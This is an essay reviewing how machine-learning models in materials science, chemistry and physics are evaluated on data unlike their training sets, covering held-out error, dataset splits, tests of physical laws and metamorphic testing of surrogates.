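If every prediction is too high by 1.2 standard deviations of the true values, R² is −0.44, although the ranking is perfect. ALIGNN's predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values for hydrogen compounds and 0.9 for oxygen compounds. The best straight-line correction raises R² to the square of the correlation, which would be 0.49 for hydrogen and 0.81 for oxygen. A chemist could therefore still use the model to rank oxygen compounds, but fitting the correction requires true values for some compounds containing the element left out of training.

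Li and colleagues looked for a property that would explain why hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen are difficult. The amount of training data did not explain it, and neither did electronegativity, since sulfur, chlorine and bromine are also electronegative and ALIGNN had an R² above 0.96 for each of them. The researchers then trained another model to predict the errors and measured which features contributed most to its corrections. For the three difficult elements, these were mainly features of the composition, not the crystal structure. This locates the problem in their chemistry, but it doesn't provide a rule that would have predicted that the model would fail for fluorine and not for chlorine.

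Apart from LLM-Prop, models with lower held-out error did better overall on elements missing from the training data. That order did not hold for the hardest elements. The random forest had the worst held-out error on the Materials Project, yet it ranked first or second for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. GMP did best for phosphorus, iodine and lithium, and ALIGNN did best by a wide margin for easier elements such as iron.

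The random forest may have succeeded partly because tree-based models can't follow a trend beyond their training data. In *Extrapolation validation (EV)*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained eleven kinds of model on simple known functions and tested them outside the training range, where the tree-based models' predictions formed a flat line even after tuning. A random forest averages answers from its training data, so it can't predict a value above the highest or below the lowest of them. This is normally a defect, but it also limits how large the model's errors can be, whereas a neural network can extend a false trend much further. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

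The ranking of the models also changed with the number of elements withheld from training. ALIGNN did better than the tree models when Li and colleagues withheld a single element from groups 3 to 5 of the periodic table, but worse when they withheld one of these groups entirely.

### Most of the new materials were not very new

Withholding a type of crystal symmetry was an easy test. ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 for every withheld space group (the most detailed classification of crystal symmetry), and the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the random split. Crystals in different symmetry classes can be almost identical, because a slight stretch turns a cubic crystal into a tetragonal one. Removing every cubic crystal from the training data therefore still leaves many similar crystals in it.

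Li and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "out of distribution". A test set is statistically out of distribution if some attribute, such as the elements present, has a different distribution from the training set. It is representationally out of distribution if its materials also lie outside the region that the training data cover in the model's feature space. To tell the two apart, they reduced the model's features to two dimensions with UMAP and estimated the density of training data around each test material. They counted a material as covered if the density exceeded a fixed threshold.

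| Withheld materials | Database | Share that the training data covered |
|---|---|---|
| Any element from period 5 | Materials Project | 93% |
| Five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |

Within a single task, predictions were much better for materials in the covered region. For oxygen compounds, ALIGNN's R² was above 0.9 inside that region and close to 0 outside it. Li and colleagues conclude that training on simpler materials and testing on those with five or more elements measures interpolation. The covered region contained 92% of the test materials, and ALIGNN's error on them was even lower than its ordinary held-out error. Earlier researchers had presented success on this test as an emergent ability of large models.

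Their diagnosis is convincing for groups of materials, but less useful as a warning about a single compound. The density threshold is a choice, a two-dimensional map loses information, and in the period 5 task density matched error size only on average. The labels "old" and "new" can also make a task look easier than it is. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on the 2018 version of the Materials Project did much worse on new compounds in the 2021 version, although nobody had withheld an element or a structure on purpose.

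### When more training does harm

Held-out error usually falls as a model gets more data or more training time, and developers of large models rely on this. Li and colleagues found that held-out error is a poor predictor of error on materials outside the region covered by the training data. When they trained XGBoost on materials without fluorine, its held-out error kept falling, but its error on fluorine compounds fell for only about 20 rounds and then rose. Increasing ALIGNN's training set from 100 to 100,000 materials without fluorine made its predictions for fluorine compounds worse.

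The largest effect was for hydrogen compounds in OQMD, where increasing the training set from about 10,000 to a million materials made ALIGNN's error five times larger. The errors were centred on zero with the small training set but shifted upwards and spread out with more data, so the model had come to rely more heavily on a pattern that does not hold for hydrogen. By contrast, errors on materials with five or more elements fell steadily as the training set grew.

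In the fluorine and hydrogen tasks, a researcher who used held-out error to decide when to stop training, or how much data to use, would have chosen a worse model for the new chemistry. Li and colleagues tuned each model's settings once, on a random sample of the whole dataset, and reused them in every task. Other settings might have reduced this problem, although it appeared in different models and databases.

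### Accuracy on the line

The strongest evidence in favour of held-out error comes from image recognition. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks. They measured the accuracy of each on held-out images from the training source and on images from a different source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points often fell almost exactly on a line:

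$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new data}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{held-out accuracy}) + b$$

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small change in accuracy is harder to achieve. If a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 90% held-out accuracy would have 78% on the new data, and one with 95% would have 87%. Held-out accuracy overstates how well both models do on the new data, but it ranks them correctly.

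For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy on a newly collected version explained 99.7% of the variation in the latter. For 162 models that classified satellite images, the figure was 98.4% on images from later years. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data moved it along the line. In Li and colleagues' fluorine task, however, more data moved the two scores in opposite directions.

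Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. In one, models had to detect tumours in slides of breast tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored between about 50% (no better than chance) and 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the answer, can be enough to make the correlation between held-out and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. For linear classifiers, they proved a lower bound on out-of-distribution error under such conditions. Chemical datasets often combine noisy measurements with thousands of molecular features, so these conditions may not be rare.

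Averaging can also produce a positive correlation. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for large subsets in which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. One task was to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data. Across all 71,433 images, the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the new images was 0.86. In a subset of 55,000 images (77%), it was −0.60.

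These two figures are compatible. Suppose a better held-out score goes with a loss of 1 percentage point on 77% of the images and a gain of 10 points on the other 23%. The average change is −0.77 + 2.30, a gain of about 1.5 points, even though the model with the better held-out score does worse on most images.

To guard against finding a negative correlation just by searching through enough subsets, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets had strong positive correlations, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had weak ones, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. In some datasets, the reversal affected far fewer images. In a test on sketches of objects, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was about 6% of the images. The search also needs the correct answers, so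 it can find a reversal only where those answers are already known.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) attributes accuracy on the line to the choice of benchmarks. A spurious correlation is a shortcut that works in the training data but is unstable elsewhere. If none of the shortcuts becomes harmful in the new data, relying on them does not hurt a model, and its held-out accuracy and its accuracy on the new data rise together. On this view, accuracy on the line is evidence about the kinds of shift researchers have tested and gives little assurance about others. Li and colleagues' results are broadly consistent with this. Held-out error ranked every model except LLM-Prop correctly across the missing elements as a whole, most of which were easy, but the ranking did not hold on the few hard ones.

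### Ten ways to split a set of molecules

Drug discovery is a good place to test this because researchers there have invented many ways to split a dataset. Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, trained 14 models on eight datasets of roughly 5,000 to 13,000 molecules each. The task was to predict a yes-or-no property, such as whether a molecule inhibits a certain liver enzyme. Three of the models were classical methods, including random forests, and eleven were graph neural networks, six of them pre-trained on other data. They scored each model by ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

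The researchers used ten splitting methods besides a random one. The most common in the field is the scaffold split, which groups molecules by their scaffold (the rings and the links between them) and keeps each group entirely in either the training or the test set. Cluster splits do the same with groups of similar molecules. The Lo-Hi split removes molecules until no test molecule exceeds a fixed similarity to any training molecule. For five of the splits, the correlations between the held-out score and the score on the withheld molecules were:

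| Split | Classical models | Graph networks | Pre-trained graph networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Scaffold | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Scaffold, ignoring atom and bond types | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| K-means clusters | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Lo-Hi | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The average drop in ROC-AUC on the scaffold split was only 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the dataset, even though the split is meant to be a hard test. Fooladi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of molecules per scaffold, which averaged 1.93. As a result, two very similar molecules often had different scaffolds and ended up on opposite sides of the split. If every molecule had its own scaffold, a scaffold split would be a random split. Scaffold splits may be harder at pharmaceutical companies, whose datasets contain long series of related compounds.

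Splitting the data by UMAP-based clusters caused the largest median drop in score, 0.088, followed by the Lo-Hi split at 0.070. The effect varied widely between datasets. With the Lo-Hi split, the average score fell from 0.88 to 0.66 on a dataset about hERG, an ion channel that drugs should not block, but rose from 0.70 to 0.77 for the liver enzyme CYP1A2.

Each of these correlations pools all eight datasets, which differ in difficulty. Under a random split, the average score was 0.87 for hERG and 0.67 for AMES, a test of whether compounds cause mutations. An easy dataset raises both scores for every model and a hard one lowers both, which produces a high correlation even if held-out scores can't rank the models within any one dataset. If scores drop more on new molecules in some datasets than in others, the pooled correlation weakens even if the models stay in the same order within each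 dataset. The table is therefore better evidence on whether a held-out score predicts the score on new molecules than on whether it picks the best model.

The evidence within single datasets is more limited. When the test set held the most dissimilar clusters, the correlation was positive for AMES, negligible for the enzyme CYP2C19 and negative for CYP3A4. Each correlation rests on 30 to 60 points, and the best and worst classical models differed by only 0.056 on average in held-out score. Chance differences between training runs can easily reorder models whose scores are this close.

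Some model rankings still clearly reverse. On hERG, the classical models averaged 0.90 on held-out data and the graph networks without pre-training averaged 0.88, but under the Lo-Hi split these scores fell to 0.64 and 0.68. Across the datasets, random forests and XGBoost lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar molecules, whereas in Li and colleagues' hardest tasks the random forest was among the best. So it isn't safe to correct for the bias of held-out error by always preferring the simpler model, or always preferring the more complex one.

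Which model is best may also depend on the score used, even on the same withheld molecules. A laboratory that can test only 100 compounds needs to know how many of the model's top 100 predictions are active. Fooladi and colleagues found that this hit rate had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.72 with ROC-AUC, depending on the split.

### Splits by author, date and type of reaction

Another way to make a test more realistic is to split the data by its source. *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry* (Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model that was trained on reactions from patents to predict the product of a reaction from its starting materials. A patent often lists many near-copies of one reaction, and a random split scatters them across the training and test sets. With that split, the model's top prediction was right 65% of the time. Accuracy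 fell to 58% when all reactions from the same document were kept on one side of the split, and to 55% when all reactions from the same author were.

In a time split, researchers train a model on data from before a certain date and test it on later data, which is how models are used in practice. Bradshaw and colleagues trained models with different cut-off years, each on the same number of reactions, and tested them on reactions from every year. Accuracy fell after the cut-off year and continued to fall as the gap grew. Yet the model trained on data up to 1996 still correctly predicted some reactions from nearly 25 years later, probably because many popular reactions stay popular.

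Accuracy was much lower on a new reaction. Chemists first reported the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which joins carbon to nitrogen, in 1994, and the patent data up to 1996 contained one example. The model trained on those data correctly predicted 5.2% of later Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, while models with later cut-offs, which had many more examples, exceeded 60%. A time split mixes new reactions with familiar ones, so average accuracy can be fairly high even when accuracy on the new reactions is close to zero.

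Bradshaw and colleagues withheld whole types of reaction from training. To account for how hard each type is in itself, they compared each result with that of a model trained on 1,000 examples of the missing type. Accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points for two subtypes of the Suzuki reaction, which joins two carbon atoms, but the training data still contained other Suzuki reactions. When those were withheld too, accuracy fell much further. For the Heck reaction, accuracy was 63% with examples and 7% without. Many of the wrong predictions had the right atoms in the wrong arrangement. When the researchers ignored both the three-dimensional arrangement and the position of the new bond, accuracy rose to 89% with examples and 42% without, so most of the loss remained.

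Time splits have a similar weakness in drug discovery. Cuccarese (2026), in *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry*, notes that chemists often publish on one series of compounds for a decade, so the same scaffolds appear on both sides of the cut-off. Cuccarese trained one model to predict which kind of change to a molecule would alter its biological activity most. Its predictions had a weak average rank correlation of 0.268 with the measured effects, not much higher than the 0.199 for a model trained on shuffled answers. On unfamiliar scaffolds the correlation was −0.31, which is worse than ranking the changes at random.

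A second model, which predicted where on a molecule small changes would have unusually large effects, did as well on unfamiliar scaffolds as in the main test. Its ranking scores were 0.913 and 0.910 respectively, compared with 0.839 for random guessing. The difficulty of a split therefore depends on what the model is predicting as well as on how much the test molecules differ from the training molecules.

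### Matching the split to the intended use

With so many splits available, a researcher could pick whichever gives the preferred answer. Fernández-Díaz, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain*, propose to let the intended use decide. They split the data several times, each time with a stricter limit t on how similar a test molecule may be to any training molecule. This gives a curve g(t), the model's score at each limit. They then take the molecules for which someone wants predictions and find the similarity of each to its nearest training molecule. If h(t) is the share of these molecules at each level of similarity, the overall score is

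$$\text{AU-GOOD} = \sum_t h(t)\,g(t)$$

Suppose model A scores 0.9 on molecules similar to the training data and 0.5 on dissimilar ones, while model B scores 0.8 and 0.7. If 80% of the intended molecules are similar, A scores 0.82 overall and B scores 0.78. If only 20% are similar, A scores 0.58 and B scores 0.72. The better model therefore depends on the share of similar molecules, and recalculating the scores for a different share requires no retraining or new reference data.

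This method resembles reweighting a validation set, but it groups molecules by a single number, their similarity to the training data, instead of estimating how common each input is. The weights are therefore much easier to calculate, but the method assumes that molecules with the same similarity are equally hard to predict on average. Li and colleagues' results for chlorine and fluorine are a reason to be cautious about this assumption, because only one of the two elements was easy to predict even though they are neighbours in the same column of the periodic table. The score also can't include molecules less similar to the training data than those in the strictest workable split.

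Fernández-Díaz and colleagues tried a range of similarity measures on six datasets and found that none was best for all of them. With a suitable measure, scores should at least improve as similarity increases. No measure achieved this reliably on a dataset of about 2,000 molecules and their ability to cross an artificial membrane. The best had a correlation of only 0.13 between the similarity limit and the score, and the researchers left the dataset out of their model comparison. They also acknowledge that no experiment has yet confirmed that using their score leads to better model choices in practice.

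### What harder splits leave unmeasured

Held-out error is a reasonable way to rank models if the new cases lie close to the training data and the models differ by more than the variation between training runs. A researcher can check both conditions without knowing the answers for the new cases. In Fooladi and colleagues' study, ranking the splits by the distance from the test molecules to their nearest training molecules gave almost the same order as ranking them by the models' actual losses, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. If the candidates in a search are much further from the training data than the held-out cases were, a small lead in held-out error is weak evidence for choosing one model over another, and a split whose test cases are about as far away as the candidates is a better guide.

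Even a very hard split uses chemistry that somebody has already studied. *Coverage bias in small molecule machine learning* (2025) compares the usual practice to testing a model in one geographic location and making claims about others. A hard split also tests a different model from the one people will use. Nobody would deploy a materials model trained without oxygen, so such a model's failure on oxygen compounds is evidence about how the method extrapolates, not an estimate of the final model's error. After the test, researchers normally retrain on all the data, so the remaining gaps are in chemistry for which they have no data.

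Hard test sets can also contain many easy cases. The organisers of BELKA, a competition to predict which small molecules bind to certain proteins, designed the test set to reward generalisation. According to *Assessing the Generalizability of Machine Learning and Physics-Based Methods with DNA-Encoded Libraries*, 66% of its molecules combined building blocks from the training set in new ways around the same core, and only 30% had both new building blocks and a different core. A single average over such a test set mostly measures performance on familiar chemistry. Once a research group chooses models by their score on a hard split, that split also becomes another validation set. A model chosen for its results when fluorine is left out of the training data may not be the best when phosphorus is left out.

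A low score on withheld data also doesn't show why a model failed. Bradshaw and colleagues tested their model on Grignard reactions with esters, in which a carbon group often adds to the same molecule twice. When trained without examples of this type, the model predicted 4.5% of the double additions correctly, compared with 91.1% when trained with them. The researchers then gave the model trained without examples its own first prediction as a new starting material, and its accuracy rose to 49.7% without further training. In many of these cases, the model could predict each addition but not that the reaction would continue after the first.

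## What does it mean for a model to approximate a physical law?

A physical law is a relation between quantities that keeps the same form and constants over a stated domain, including cases nobody has measured. Kepler's third law is an example. If T is the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun, in years, and a is its average distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's, then

$$T = a^{3/2}$$

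Kepler knew of six planets, but his third law also holds for Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781. Uranus is 19.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so the law correctly gives it a period of 84 years. An astronomer could instead have fitted a separate curve to the past positions of each of the six planets. Each curve might predict its own planet's later positions almost perfectly, and so have a tiny held-out error, but none of them would give the period of a seventh planet. A generalised law covers many systems with one relation, so it can be applied to a new system by changing the inputs, without refitting.

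Laws reach this far because they stay the same under changes of place and time, and often of scale too. For example, the pattern of flow past a long cylinder depends only on the Reynolds number,

$$Re = \frac{UD}{\nu}$$

where U is the speed of the fluid, D is the cylinder's diameter and ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. Water flowing at 1 m/s past a cylinder 1 cm wide has the same Reynolds number as water flowing at 0.1 m/s past one 10 cm wide, so an engineer who has measured one flow can work out the other.

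Some laws also hold when the composition changes. Coulomb's law gives the energy of two charges at a distance r as $E = kq_1q_2/r$, and the constant k is the same whatever carries the charges. Fitting each pairing of 80 kinds of ion separately would take 3,240 energy curves, while Coulomb's law needs only one constant and 80 charges.

These rules have limits too. A fluid compresses when it flows near the speed of sound, and the Reynolds number alone no longer determines the flow. Coulomb's law alone no longer gives the force between two ions once their electron clouds overlap.

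A model doesn't have to contain a formula to approximate a law. If g is the law, D is its domain and ε is a tolerance, the model f approximates the law when

$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D$$

Nobody can check every x in D, and held-out data may cover only a small part of it, so researchers test weaker claims.

### Three claims about a model

Someone who writes that a model "has learned the physics" may mean that it obeys known constraints, that it has recovered the governing relation, or that it applies that relation correctly in a new setting. These claims need different evidence:

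| Claim | What researchers measure | Do they need true answers? | What a pass implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys a constraint | How far the model's outputs violate it | Usually not | The outputs are free of one kind of error on the inputs tested |
| Has recovered the relation | How well a formula or quantity extracted from the model matches the law | They need the law itself, or new experiments to test the formula | The model behaves like the law in the region they examined |
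| Applies the relation in a new setting | The model's error on cases from that setting | Yes | The model is accurate there, for whatever reason |

For example, the square-root law requires a pendulum's period to double when its length quadruples. The straight line fitted to lengths between 0.5 and 1.5 m gives 1.99 seconds at 1 m and 5.06 seconds at 4 m, a ratio of 2.55, so it fails this test, which requires no measurement at 4 m. The formula T = √(L/g), which lacks the factor of 2π, passes the test exactly, but its periods are too short by a factor of 6.3 at every length. Satisfying a constraint, whether this one or conservation of energy in a molecular simulation, is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be right.

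To test whether a model has recovered a law, researchers often use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces the model's predictions. If the search returned T = 2.006√L for a pendulum model, both the form and the constant would match the law, since 2π/√9.81 is 2.006. Researchers can also look inside the model. Creed and colleagues describe a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on a large set of molecules called OMol25. Some of its internal representations were partly consistent with Coulomb's law, which nobody had built into it. Creed and colleagues call such results preliminary. Such a match also doesn't show whether the model's predictions depend on the matching part. Researchers could test this by altering that part and checking whether the predictions change as the law requires.

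Use in a new setting is the hardest of the three to achieve. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) sets five tasks, each of which trains potentials on simulations of some molecules and tests them on others. Most potentials did well on the task that only extended chains of fragments. On the other four, errors were often about ten times as large on new molecules as on familiar ones, and fine-tuned foundation models did not do meaningfully better than models trained from scratch. Many potentials have physical constraints built in, so obeying these constraints was evidently not enough for accuracy on new molecules.

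Success in a new setting doesn't show that a model has recovered a physical law either. Creed and colleagues treat reliability far from the training data and the discovery of new principles as separate routes to new physics. Their best example of such reliability is MACE-MP-0, a foundation potential trained on crystals near equilibrium that could still run stable simulations of liquids and interfaces. But a simulation can be stable without being accurate, and a potential might transfer to liquids because small groups of atoms in a liquid resemble some of those in crystals.

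### Is accuracy the only standard?

Machine learning researchers usually call a model good if it predicts held-out data well. In *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, Hogg and Villar (2024) argue that natural science has a stricter standard. A physical theory should explain data in several domains and connect to principles that have strong independent support, such as conservation laws and invariances. Edwin Hubble and Milton Humason's finding that the universe is expanding was important because it revealed something about the age and history of the universe and confirmed a prediction of general relativity. The finding also made it possible to predict the redshifts of new galaxies, but Hogg and Villar point out that nobody would have cared as much about a neural network that predicted the redshifts of held-out galaxies.

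Their other main example is less convincing. They write that Ptolemy's model of the planets predicted held-out data as accurately as Kepler's, and that astronomers preferred Kepler's because it fitted other ideas, such as a Sun-centred system. But Kepler's tables of 1627 were much more accurate than earlier ones, and this helped to win astronomers over. Part of the argument still holds. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles can match any regular path if it has enough circles, so a sufficiently elaborate version could have equalled Kepler's accuracy on the planets then known, though it would not have predicted the period of Uranus.

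Hogg and Villar also have a practical concern about emulators, which are models that have learned to reproduce a simulation's results. Cosmologists often use them in place of simulations that take a lot of computing. Suppose that two experiments rely on emulators, and one finds what everybody expected while the other finds something very surprising about neutrinos. Repeating either analysis with full simulations would take a great deal of computing, so researchers will probably recheck only the surprising one. An emulator error that happens to produce the expected answer is therefore likely to go unnoticed. Extra tests of the emulator would help, but no finite number of them can cover all the possible starting conditions in cosmology. Hogg and Villar see more promise in building symmetries, conservation laws and equation solvers into the models.

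They don't apply this standard to every use. Astronomers who map the oldest light in the universe have to subtract the glow of the Milky Way, and an accurate model of that glow is enough even if nobody understands it. Similarly, it doesn't matter how a model came up with a candidate drug if a laboratory will test the drug.

There is also evidence that a model with a lower error score can represent the physics less accurately. *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2026) compares models that forecast the measured flow around an aerofoil, a wing-shaped body. A convolutional neural operator had a lower relative velocity error than the reference model (0.102 against 0.121) but a higher error in the energy of the velocity fluctuations (0.653 against 0.533).

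Chakraborty and Chen then weakened the reference model's predicted fluctuations by 2.5% along the flow and 6.5% across it. Both error scores improved slightly, but the model had already predicted only about 82% of the measured fluctuation energy, and the change reduced this to 76%. The velocity error improved because the average squared error is smallest when predicted fluctuations are only ρ times as strong as the real ones, where ρ is the correlation between the two. A model that minimises squared error therefore tends to make flows too calm when it can't predict the details. Chakraborty and Chen studied one aerofoil and chose the amount of weakening with the same data, so they present this as a stress test. They don't claim that agreement on fluctuation energy would prove a model physically correct.

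In the 2025 talk *Relativity wasn't in the training set*, Miles Cranmer asks why physics generalises so much better than machine learning. Cranmer judges a model only by how accurately it predicts, including on unseen, future data, and attributes the difference to physicists reusing ideas that have already worked on other problems. The theories that physicists may say they prefer for their simplicity seem simple because their parts are familiar, and the parts are familiar because they have been so useful. People find addition simple for this reason, although it is very abstract. Tools that work in one domain often work in others, perhaps because every problem exists in the same universe with the same physics. Cranmer also warns against dismissing a theory for being complex, since people once considered every "simple" model complex.

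Symbolic regression provides some support for this. According to Cranmer, it generalises best when the search uses operations common in the relevant field. The dilogarithm, a special function that often appears in particle physics, is a sensible building block there but not in biology. Shorter formulas also generalise better, which fits Cranmer's account and the usual preference for simplicity equally well.

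Cranmer sees foundation models as another way of reusing parts, since one network can learn from many kinds of physics before it specialises. Even pre-training on cat videos helps such a network predict physical systems. Cranmer suggests that the videos and the physics share a basic continuity in space and time. If so, better transfer can come from something far more general than the new system's governing law, so it is weak evidence that a model has recovered that law.

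Cranmer's standard is closer to Hogg and Villar's than it first appears, because unseen, future data can come from outside the training distribution. They disagree mainly over whether a theory has value beyond its predictions. Someone who cares only about predictions still has a reason to test for physical laws, because in a region where no true answers are available, there may be little else to test. Hogg and Villar end with a concession to the other side, suggesting that a sound philosophy of science might give data more weight than scientists now do. Their reason is that theories of gravity have changed and will probably change again, while the data remain.

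Tests of law can also suffer from the usual problems of benchmarks. Creed and colleagues distinguish representational benchmarks, which measure a model's intrinsic properties, from pragmatic ones, which imitate real use. A pragmatic benchmark might record how long a simulation at high temperature runs before its energy diverges. This helps people choose a potential, but the measure can become unreliable once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). A representational benchmark is harder to game, but it may reveal little about how useful a potential is. It can also lead to the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure and ignore everything else.

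Matbench Discovery, the main leaderboard for materials potentials, combines both kinds of measurement. Its top scores are now so close together that further gains may reflect inconsistencies in the reference data. Newer benchmarks such as MLIP-Arena test physical behaviour more directly.

### Comparing two predictions instead of checking one

Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, checks a model without a right answer for any input. The tester changes an input in a way whose effect follows from a law, and then compares the model's two outputs. If A is the change to the input x and B is the change that the law requires in the output, a correct model satisfies

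$$f(Ax) = B\,f(x)$$

In the pendulum test, A made the length four times greater and B doubled the period. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, applied the method to surrogates, which are fast models that stand in for slow simulations. Their main example was MeshGraphNets, a graph neural network that predicts how a fluid flows past a cylinder in a channel. It works on a mesh, a net of points covering the channel. A test of mirror symmetry has four steps:

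1. Give the model a flow and record the velocities it predicts for the next moment.
2. Reflect the flow across the channel. Each point (x, y) moves to (x, −y), the velocity across the channel changes sign, and the labels for the walls, inlet and outlet move with the points.
3. Run the model on the reflected flow.
4. Reflect the second prediction back and compare it with the first.

The size of the violation is the difference between the two predictions relative to the size of the first:

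$$V = \frac{\lVert B^{-1}f(Ax) - f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

If the channel is symmetric, V should be zero apart from rounding. A channel with a bump on one wall is not symmetric, so even a perfect model would fail the test there. Li, Yang and colleagues therefore accept a relation only if it meets four conditions. First, the relation must have a basis in physics or in the design of the software. Second, the case must satisfy the relation's assumptions. Third, the boundaries must keep their meaning after the change, and the outputs must remain comparable. Fourth, the tolerance must be larger than the measurement error, since otherwise a small violation could be a numerical artefact.

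The model's median error on ordinary one-step predictions was only 0.022, but its median violation in the mirror test was 0.74. However, the cylinder was 7.2 mm off-centre and the reflected mesh points did not land on existing ones, so exact symmetry did not apply. The violation was about four times the estimated effect of the mismatch between the points, but that estimate came from the same imperfect reflection. Li, Yang and colleagues could not tell how much of the violation came from the model.

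One test of mirror symmetry used a perfectly symmetric mesh for a channel with no cylinder. The violation was 1.10, meaning that the two predictions differed by more than the size of the first. Six trained versions of the model failed on all three inputs tested. This is good evidence that the model had not learned mirror symmetry, but the empty channel was unlike its training data, so the violation may be a different size in ordinary use.

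Conservation of mass raised a different problem. In an incompressible fluid, as much must flow into any small region as flows out, which means that the divergence of the velocity is zero:

$$\nabla \cdot \mathbf{u} = 0$$

On this coarse mesh, even the reference simulation seemed to violate the equation, so there was no fair absolute tolerance. Li, Yang and colleagues postponed the absolute test and checked only whether the model's divergence was more than 50% above the simulation's. It was within 1% of the simulation's. This relative test needs a reference solution, so it gives up the main advantage of metamorphic testing.

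For air flowing past an aerofoil at close to the speed of sound, they rejected the same equation outright. The density of the air varied by a typical factor of 2.25 across the flow, and a model that kept the divergence at zero would have been wrong. The correct law includes the density ρ:

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} + \nabla \cdot (\rho \mathbf{u}) = 0$$

They also rejected mirror symmetry for the aerofoil, because it met the air at an angle.

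A model can pass one test and fail another on the same data. Li, Yang and colleagues trained six Fourier neural operators, which process a field as a sum of waves, on the heat equation and Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow. On a domain whose opposite edges join up, shifting the input must shift the output by the same amount. The models passed this test in all 24 cases, with violations close to rounding error. They failed a conservation test in all 24, because the total of the predicted quantity drifted more than in the reference calculation. On a domain with fixed edges, a shift changes the problem, so the researchers rejected the shift test there.

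Models pass some physical tests because of how they are built. Renumbering the mesh points did not change the predictions of MeshGraphNets, but its structure guarantees this, so the test checks the software and is not evidence that the model learned any physics. The same is true of rotation tests on many interatomic potentials. Rotating a molecule must rotate the forces and leave the energy unchanged, and potentials such as MACE have this property by design. Others, including Orb and PET, have to learn it from data, so a rotation test is informative for them. According to Creed and colleagues, it is still unclear how much the remaining symmetry errors matter in practice.

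Li, Yang and colleagues also planted ten faults in the MeshGraphNets software, such as swapped velocity components, and their tests detected five.

### A model that responded to future loads

Engineers can apply similar tests to solid structures. In a linear elastic structure, the displacement under two loads together is the sum of the displacements under each alone, and doubling the stiffness halves the displacement. When a load varies over time, the response must also be causal. If two load histories p and p′ are identical up to a time t₀, the predicted motions u and u′ must be identical up to that time, whatever happens afterwards:

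$$p(t) = p'(t) \text{ for all } t \le t_0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u(t) = u'(t) \text{ for all } t \le t_0$$

*Physics-Audited Agentic Discovery in Scientific Machine Learning* (2026) describes a system that uses checks of this kind while language-model agents design surrogates. The system fixes the scoring method before the design search begins and turns the relevant physics into requirements that a computer can check. It then tests every trained candidate and separately searches the permitted inputs for large violations. The search for violations needs no reference solutions.

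In an example with moving structures, a surrogate chosen only for its low error had a similar mean error to the one the audited system selected. The audited system's surrogate passed a strict causality check, but the other failed because its predictions responded to loads that had not yet been applied.

A model that receives the whole load history at once can easily learn to use later loads to predict earlier motion. This can happen when the loads in the training data follow regular patterns, because later loads then carry information about earlier ones. Testing on held-out histories with the same patterns would not expose the fault, but under an unexpected blow the model could predict that the structure moves before the blow lands.

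The physics checks did not always separate good models from bad ones. In one static-load example, the surrogate selected by the audited system had a lower validation error than the one chosen on error alone, but both passed the same linear elasticity checks.

### When the whole equation is known

Most constraints rule out only some wrong answers. With a complete governing equation, a checker can sometimes limit the error itself without knowing the true solution. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, demonstrates this for an electrode used to treat heart tissue. The electric potential u in the tissue and blood satisfies

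$$\nabla \cdot (\sigma \nabla u) = 0$$

where σ is the conductivity. One quantity of interest is the impedance Z, the ratio of voltage to current.

The checker needs two fields from the solver or surrogate. The first is a potential v with the right values at the electrode (1 volt) and the ground (0 volts). The second is a current F that conserves charge exactly. For a given voltage, the true potential has the lowest energy of all potentials with those boundary values. For a given total current, the true current loses the least energy of all currents that conserve charge. If F carries a total of 1 ampere, these two principles trap the impedance between two numbers that the checker can calculate:

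$$\frac{1}{\int \sigma |\nabla v|^2\, dV} \;\le\; Z \;\le\; \int \frac{|\mathbf{F}|^2}{\sigma}\, dV$$

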